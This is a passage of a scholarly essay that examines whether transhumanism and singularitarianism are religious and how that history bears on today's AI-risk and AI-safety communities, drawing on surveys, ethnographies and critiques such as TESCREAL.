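Surveys can at least show whether transhumanists consider themselves religious. The most useful figures come from the World Transhumanist Association, which surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005 and received more than 1,100 responses. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, classes 62% as "secular, atheist", made up of atheists (30%), agnostics (16%), secular humanists (9%) and people with some other non-theistic philosophy (7%). Another 24% were religious or spiritual, and the rest chose neither or didn't know. Hughes also writes that most transhumanists "are in fact atheist," although fewer than a third of respondents chose that label.

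The members agreed much more about the source of human progress, which 93% said would come from human accomplishment rather than "divine intervention, grace, or redemption." Many of the religious members must have been among that 93%.

A later poll found more atheists. According to First Things' *Transhumanism is Religion for Atheists*, 59.88% of readers of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, were atheists and 10.78% were agnostics. The percentages it lists are all consistent with 167 respondents, too few to justify two decimal places. The article presents the result as evidence that transhumanism is a religion for atheists. Someone on Farman's side could cite the same figure as evidence that transhumanism is secular, and no percentage of atheists could settle the disagreement.

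Hughes also reports a pilot survey of 430 people by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge. About a third of the atheists and agnostics approved of mind uploading, compared with 10 to 20% of firm believers in God. Farman would expect this difference, but so would anyone who sees uploading as a substitute for heaven.

These figures mostly describe transhumanists, many of whom are not singularitarians. In the 2013 reader survey, a third of the transhumanists were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism. Among its supporters, only 52% expected new technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2050," compared with 31% of everyone else. This is a problem for Geraci's apocalyptic interpretation, because apocalyptic believers expect the end soon. His evidence comes from famous books, and people who share some of the hopes in them may not expect the same timetable.

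Motives are harder to measure. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, drew on 818 responses to another survey and described the typical transhumanist's main motivation as curiosity, whereas Geraci finds alienation from bodily life in Moravec. However, online respondents may be more willing to report curiosity than fear of death.

### Mormons, churches and engineers

Some transhumanists are openly religious. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) reported that it had 120 members at the end of 2010, of whom 77% belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and 77% were theists. All supported the Transhumanist Declaration. Bialecki, who did fieldwork among Mormon transhumanists, recalls on the CASTAC blog that a former marine at a conference in Provo, Utah, held a hand in front of his face and explained that he had altered his body so that he could feel electricity.

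Bialecki says that Mormonism and transhumanism "rhyme." As Farman summarises the idea in his 2022 entry, people in both traditions hope to raise the dead, believe that humans can become gods and can imagine worlds within worlds. Mormon transhumanists noticed these likenesses and built on them. Since words can rhyme without one coming from the other, Bialecki can take the resemblance seriously without treating transhumanism as a form of Mormonism.

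Farman calls this approach nuanced, but adds that transhumanism has as much in common with panpsychism (the view that mind is present throughout nature) and forms of animism that include machines as with Mormonism. If transhumanism resembles so many worldviews, its resemblance to Mormonism reveals less about what transhumanism is. The resemblance does help explain how a Latter-day Saint can become a transhumanist without giving anything up.

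Bialecki thinks Farman's argument has to be weighed against groups that have taken on religious trappings, and he names Terasem, the Turing Church and the Church of Perpetual Life. Terasem, which staged the mock trial of Bina48, calls its statement of belief "The Truths of Terasem." Giulio Prisco, who flew to New York in 2009 to support the Singularity Summit, founded the Turing Church. Cannon (2019) describes the church as a minimalist "cosmic religion" that Prisco intended "to complement traditional religion."

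These groups show that some people want transhumanism to be a religion, not that it already was one. If it had been, Prisco would hardly have needed to found a church. Geraci also counts organisations with no such trappings, such as the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which aims to preserve minds by uploading them. Bainbridge, a founding member, expects science to banish religion by delivering real rewards where religion offers only psychological compensation. Geraci therefore has to classify Bainbridge as religious even though Bainbridge looks forward to the end of religion. That is possible, because people can be wrong about what they are doing, but a resemblance to religion isn't enough to establish it.

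People Unlimited is a harder case for Farman. Its members say they are proof that physical immortality is possible, even though their founder has died. Cohen (2021) reports in *There is Mind All Over the Body* that they also accept that members can still die. This looks similar to religious groups that have kept their faith after a prophecy failed, but investors and political parties also survive failed predictions.

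### Fedorov and the duty to raise the dead

Historians can trace the religious roots of transhumanism more directly in Russia than in America, where they mostly have to infer them. The anthropologist Anya Bernstein found that Russian transhumanism goes back to Nikolai Fedorov, an ascetic nineteenth-century librarian. As Bialecki recounts in Public Books, Fedorov combined Orthodox spirituality with the hope that science would one day make people immortal. Humanity's "common task" would then be to resurrect everyone who had ever lived. Later thinkers developed his ideas into Russian Cosmism, a school that survived communist attempts to suppress it.

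Not all the Russians Bernstein studied call themselves Cosmists, and they disagree about whether to treat the mind as spiritual or mechanical. But Fedorov's themes recur in their projects, from cryonics to networks that would join human minds to supercomputers. Russian transhumanists tend to think about kin and the collective, and to want to restore the past as well as transform the future. The Americans in Farman's book are more individualistic. American immortalists typically want to avoid their own deaths, while Fedorov's followers also feel a duty to their ancestors.

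The Russian case is better evidence than anything in Kurzweil's books for Geraci's general claim that religious surroundings shape what people hope for from technology. It also shows that one sort of Christianity doesn't lead to one sort of transhumanism. But the religious origins of Russian transhumanism don't establish what its followers believe now. Orthodox clergy disapprove of cryonics, and decades of Soviet science, with its own utopian ambitions, separate Fedorov from today's laboratories. Bialecki argues more generally on the CASTAC blog that scholars who trace the wish for immortality back to the epic of Gilgamesh mistake "genealogical linkage for fixed identity."

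### Is divinity inside the world or outside it?

Langford, in her comment on Farman's book, asks which kind of religion shaped the secular, rather than how religious the secular is. She divides cosmologies into pantheist ones, in which divinity is within the world, and nonpantheist ones, in which it is outside the world. Secular people, she argues, inherited a nonpantheist cosmology, removed the god and kept a world of matter without soul. Immortalists also kept the idea of a self that can exist apart from its body, much as a god can exist apart from the world. In her view, this is why they think of death as an end rather than as one more transformation.

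In his published response, Farman agrees that the separation of mind from world is the key split, and that the line Langford draws follows it "to some extent." But he argues that secular thinkers were not simply continuing Christianity, since they set out to abolish the Christian soul. They also dismissed animist spirits as equally unreal, grouping together two kinds of cosmology that Langford separates. The categories also do not divide as neatly as she needs, since some Christians found God within nature, and some animists see intention and character in many kinds of being without believing in anything divine.

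Farman also doubts that the idea of uploading comes from nonpantheism. New Age and Eastern ideas influenced Silicon Valley. The Shipibo-Conibo healers he has worked with often talk about leaving their bodies and entering others, so monotheists evidently did not invent the idea of a mind that can travel.

Farman's SSRC essay includes another example that counts against Langford's argument, though he didn't write it as a reply to her. The anthropologist Alfred Gell described Polynesian cosmologies with no creator outside the world, in which everything had separated out of an original unity. By Langford's reasoning, people who believed this should have been fairly calm about returning to that unity. According to Gell, they feared dissolving back into it and tattooed their whole bodies to hold themselves together. After death, others had to peel off the tattooed skin so that the person could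 rejoin the whole. Gell had not done the fieldwork himself, and Farman includes the qualification "if we accept" his interpretation. If we do, people who believe the sacred is within the world can also be anxious about endings.

Singularitarians are hard to place on Langford's line. Uploading requires a self that can leave its body, which puts them on the nonpantheist side. But in Kurzweil's account, the whole universe becomes intelligent, and Dorobantu thinks pantheism describes this account better than atheism does. Langford allows that her disagreement with Farman may be "little more than a difference of emphasis."

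### Definitions and fieldwork

Singularitarians are almost automatically religious by Chidester's definition, since they spend much of their time discussing what humans are in relation to something superhuman. But the same definition makes many other people religious, including philosophers who write about humans and animals. If religion requires a god or spirits, Kurzweil's followers mostly fall outside it, unless a superintelligence counts as a god. Farman and Geraci could agree on every fact about the Singularity Summit and still disagree about what to call it, so more interviews would not help anyone choose between these definitions.

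They also disagree about causes, which fieldwork could help to establish. Geraci needs to show that apocalyptic religion reached singularitarians and shaped their expectations, through their families, their reading or the culture at large. Upbringing alone is weak evidence. In *2022 Survey Results*, a report on a small survey of the rationalist forum LessWrong, about two-thirds of those who gave a religious background were from Catholic or Protestant ones, but so are many Americans who have never thought about the Singularity. Life histories would be more useful, particularly if they showed that people raised on the Book of Revelation expect a sudden end while people raised without it expect a gradual change.

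Farman's claim that secular people feel the loss of a cosmic purpose could be checked in a similar way. An anthropologist could ask singularitarians what they believed before they came across the idea of the singularity, and whether they had felt that anything was missing.

Comparisons between countries would help too. Geraci wrote in 2010 that scholars had no idea how India's religious traditions might affect robotics there. But an engineer in Bangalore who repeats Kurzweil's story may just have read Kurzweil. Researchers would therefore learn most from places where people have changed the story, as the Russians did.

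## What the article can and cannot say about today's AI-risk communities

In 2009 Farman could meet most of the leading singularitarians in one hallway. Since then, a much larger AI-risk community has formed, made up of researchers, funders and writers who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Farman's article applies to this community mainly because some of its founders came from the movement he studied.

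### From the Singularity to existential risk

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide readership, had an equally transhumanist past. Farman notes in his 2022 encyclopedia entry that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Bostrom later set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Anders Sandberg was one of his first hires. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, both men had belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community that Bostrom joined in the 1990s. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the whole field of AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

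Farman thinks transhumanist values came with them. In the 2022 entry, he argues that Bostrom ranks posthuman life above human life. He quotes a 2002 paper in which Bostrom describes one kind of existential risk, where human life continues but "the potential of humankind to develop into posthumanity is permanently thwarted." Farman finds it paradoxical that a risk to humanity could leave humans alive.

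Farman's quotation is Bostrom's description of the "crunch," the second of his four classes of existential risk, not his definition of existential risk itself. In the same paper, Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." His other three classes are the "bang," in which a sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life; the "shriek," in which some kind of posthumanity arises but realises only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable, perhaps because a single uploaded mind has taken over; and the "whimper," in which a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

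So in two of the four classes, posthumans exist and the result is still a disaster. This is hard to reconcile with Farman's claim that the power, accuracy and speed of computers become "the utmost measures of worth" in Bostrom's kind of thinking. But Farman is right about the crunch. Bostrom's 2002 scheme would put a world of healthy, contented people who never became posthuman on the same list as extinction, which would surprise most people.

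By 2013, Bostrom had redefined an existential risk as one that threatens either premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of "potential for desirable future development." He replaced the crunch with "permanent stagnation," in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. People with no wish to become posthuman can accept the new definition, since they can decide for themselves what is desirable. They may still object to permanent stagnation, because any civilisation that chooses to stop developing technology would count as a failure, however well its people live. Farman has identified something Bostrom did believe, but he treats one part of Bostrom's scheme as the whole.

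Most arguments about AI risk concern "bangs", or sudden extinction, so a woman can fear that a machine will kill her children without having any opinion about posthumanity.

### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Social scientists who study the AI safety field today usually ask how it works as an institution and seldom ask about death or the universe. The information scientist Shazeda Ahmed and four Princeton colleagues wrote the best-known of these studies, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They call the field an "epistemic community," meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members draw on effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and career, and on longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future.

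In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that her team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They then analysed web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Their paper opens with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads safety research on the forums in her spare time, and everything she does to educate herself draws her further into the community.

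The people they found had mostly studied computing, engineering, mathematics or statistics, with some from philosophy and physics. These people shared a short list of books. They often posted research online without peer review and built on one another's posts quickly, because they thought the matter was urgent. They had their own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations. In an undated interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed adds that philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She is critical of all this, much as Farman was of the Summit.

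Her team's starting point may make the field look more united than it is. A funder tends to choose people who share his outlook, so one man's grantees will resemble each other more than AI-safety researchers in general do. *AI extreme risk philanthropic sector*, a scholarly history of the funders, describes "a loose set of communities" and treats the boundaries between them as an open question.

Members of the field also make some of the criticisms that outsiders make. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), 17 AI-safety experts answered a standard list of questions. The mistakes they saw in their community included insularity, overreliance on theoretical arguments and helping to start a race between developers. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for a related weakness in ten papers on alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims compatible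 with human values. None cited an independent check of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. With ten papers and one coder, this is only a pilot, but it suggests that Ahmed was right to examine how the field decides what it knows.

None of these studies tests Farman's explanation. The 17 experts talked about when human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the community should do. They could discuss all of this without revealing whether they feared death or found the universe meaningless. Ahmed's newer fieldwork may come closer because, according to LUMA's *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, it concerns the utopias and dystopias that American AI engineers imagine.

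### Billionaires in an enchanted universe

Genovese does apply Farman's explanation directly, but to Thiel, Musk and Bezos. He connects their private space companies, and Thiel's support for floating cities beyond the reach of governments, with the belief in an intelligent universe. But his source for attributing this belief to the three men is Farman's 2012 article. That article is based on fieldwork with immortalists, so it cannot establish what Bezos thinks, and Genovese needed to cite something Bezos had said.

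Farman gives an example for Musk, who often talks about our universe being a simulation in an alien supercomputer. But this cosmology differs from Kurzweil's. If aliens programmed the universe, its purpose is whatever they had in mind, which might be entertainment, and this doesn't imply that matter tends towards intelligence.

Genovese also writes that people know Yudkowsky as the "spiritual founder" of effective altruism. Ahmed credits graduate students in philosophy at Oxford and Cambridge, which is much closer to the usual history. The difference matters because effective altruists supplied much of the AI-risk community's money and many of its recruits. Many of the community's members came to AI through charity, after asking how to help the poor most cheaply. If Yudkowsky had founded effective altruism, the community would descend almost entirely from the singularitarians.

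### Eugenics and race

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation in the same journal issue as Ahmed's paper. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, as listed on *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. In the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that the values behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism therefore remain.

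Critics who trace AI-risk research back to eugenics have some good evidence. Julian Huxley was a eugenicist, and Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic" pressures among the existential risks it calls "crunches", meaning that less intelligent people might have more children until civilisation could no longer sustain itself. (Bostrom added that measured IQ had in fact been rising, and that new technology would probably overtake the problem.) But this ancestry doesn't show that today's researchers share the early eugenicists' prejudices, which would take different evidence.

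Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It doesn't indicate what someone thinks about building superintelligence, since it covers both Goertzel, who has said he would die for a superbeing, and Yudkowsky, who wants to stop people from making one.

Farman's own political criticism, in the 2022 entry, is mainly about who appears in the future transhumanists imagine. He argues that they talk about humanity in general but picture white Americans or other Western-educated city dwellers. They promise freedom from the body and from labour without mentioning the servants, slaves and low-paid workers who have always made such freedom possible for a few. He compares the line between enhanced people and ordinary *Homo sapiens* with the one colonisers drew between "civilised" and "primitive." He also mentions exceptions, including a proposal for a Black transhumanist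 liberation theology. His criticism depends less on intellectual ancestry than Gebru and Torres's does, since someone could repeat a colonial pattern without knowing about Huxley.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook papers on AI ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

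Part of this follows from the definitions, as the two researchers acknowledge, because they normally counted work on social bias as ethics. They therefore checked the wording separately and found that, of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. In the most telling cases, several teams had found that safety methods such as toxicity filters or alignment training worked badly for racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. They presented this as an ethics problem, although a filter that fails in this way is surely a faulty safety measure.

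Silva and Oduro explain the pattern using the work of the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, whom Farman also cites. Wynter argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented all human beings. On this view, safety researchers count events as catastrophes if they would affect him.

Another explanation for Silva and Oduro's figures is that engineers who write about models may leave out people of all races. Safety abstracts rarely mention the catastrophes either. More than a third described no harm, and only 28 papers dealt mainly with scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or keeping AI under control. Most were about the internal workings of models, attacks on them or ways of training them. Counting how often ordinary machine-learning papers mention race would help test this explanation, but Silva and Oduro coded race only in safety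 and ethics papers.

Some of the dispute is about what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, which would include a study of racist hiring software. Classifying such a study as AI safety would not in itself help job applicants, but it would change Silva and Oduro's count and could affect which studies get funded.

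### Where a belief comes from

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot discounts warnings about AI because they resemble religious stories of the end of the world. He concludes that they matter less for policy and are "more interesting as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties." But accounts of nuclear war also resemble the Book of Revelation, and nuclear war is a real danger. Judging whether a superintelligence would be dangerous requires examining the machine and the arguments about it. The history of the people who first worried about it can't settle the question.

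The origins of a belief can still be a reason to distrust the person who holds it. An immortalist who needs superintelligence to revive his frozen body has a motive for expecting it soon. We should give his forecast less weight, without assuming the opposite, and consult people who lack that motive. In 1960, long before the Singularity Institute existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of "the dominance of the machine," according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Wiener had ties to this tradition, since he founded cybernetics, from which transhumanists later took some of their ideas about mind. But his warning was about machines that might escape human control and did not involve any promise of eternal life.

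Many people have also joined the field too recently to share its founders' past. Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Roytburg and Miller, who define safety more broadly, found 9,634 authors who had published on safety but not on ethics in those years. The newcomers may still have picked up the founders' ideas, since Ahmed found them reading the same few books.

The technical work, though, requires researchers to believe much less. Roytburg and Miller describe how an influential paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the philosophers' fears into engineering problems. The fear of a machine that dismantles people to make paperclips became the problem of "negative side effects," where a system damages something its designers forgot to mention. Researchers can study this with a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. They don't need a view about the purpose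 of the universe to do so, and Farman's article gives no reason to suppose they have one.

### Who wants to be replaced?

Farman's singularitarians expected humans to fulfil their purpose by creating minds that would make humanity obsolete. Much of the AI-risk community now campaigns against creating those minds. Yudkowsky argues, in Roytburg and Miller's summary, that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included people with no known interest in cryonics, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. Campaigners also held street protests in 2026. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign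 group PauseAI, spoke at one called Stop the AI Race, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

Some prominent people still welcome successors. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that he thought it inevitable that digital intelligence or augmented humans would succeed us. He described this as one of the great stages of the universe: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. He thought people should be proud of their part in it. This is very close to Kurzweil's epochs, and it includes both the mastery and the obsolescence of Farman's subtitle. The 2012 article therefore describes Sutton better than it describes the campaigners who oppose such a succession. It doesn't follow that Sutton holds this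 view to replace a lost religion or ease a fear of death. An interviewer would have to ask him about that.

The leaders of the AI companies are harder to classify. Suppose one of them promised never to build superintelligence if it meant losing human control. Taken at face value, the promise would contradict Farman's 2022 claim that transhumanists value superintelligence above human interests, at least if he meant it to cover people who run AI companies. It would even conflict with Bostrom's old scheme, in which never building superintelligence could well count as a crunch. But the promise would not constrain a company until it had to choose between superintelligence and human control, and its engineers could keep building more capable systems in the meantime.

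Keeping control of superintelligence would not prevent human obsolescence either. Goertzel expected humans to carry on much as ants and pigs do. If a company kept its superintelligence under control, people could command machines that surpassed them at every kind of thinking and could switch those machines off. People would be in a much stronger position than pigs, but they would still be obsolete to anyone who believes that human life matters because of its intelligence.
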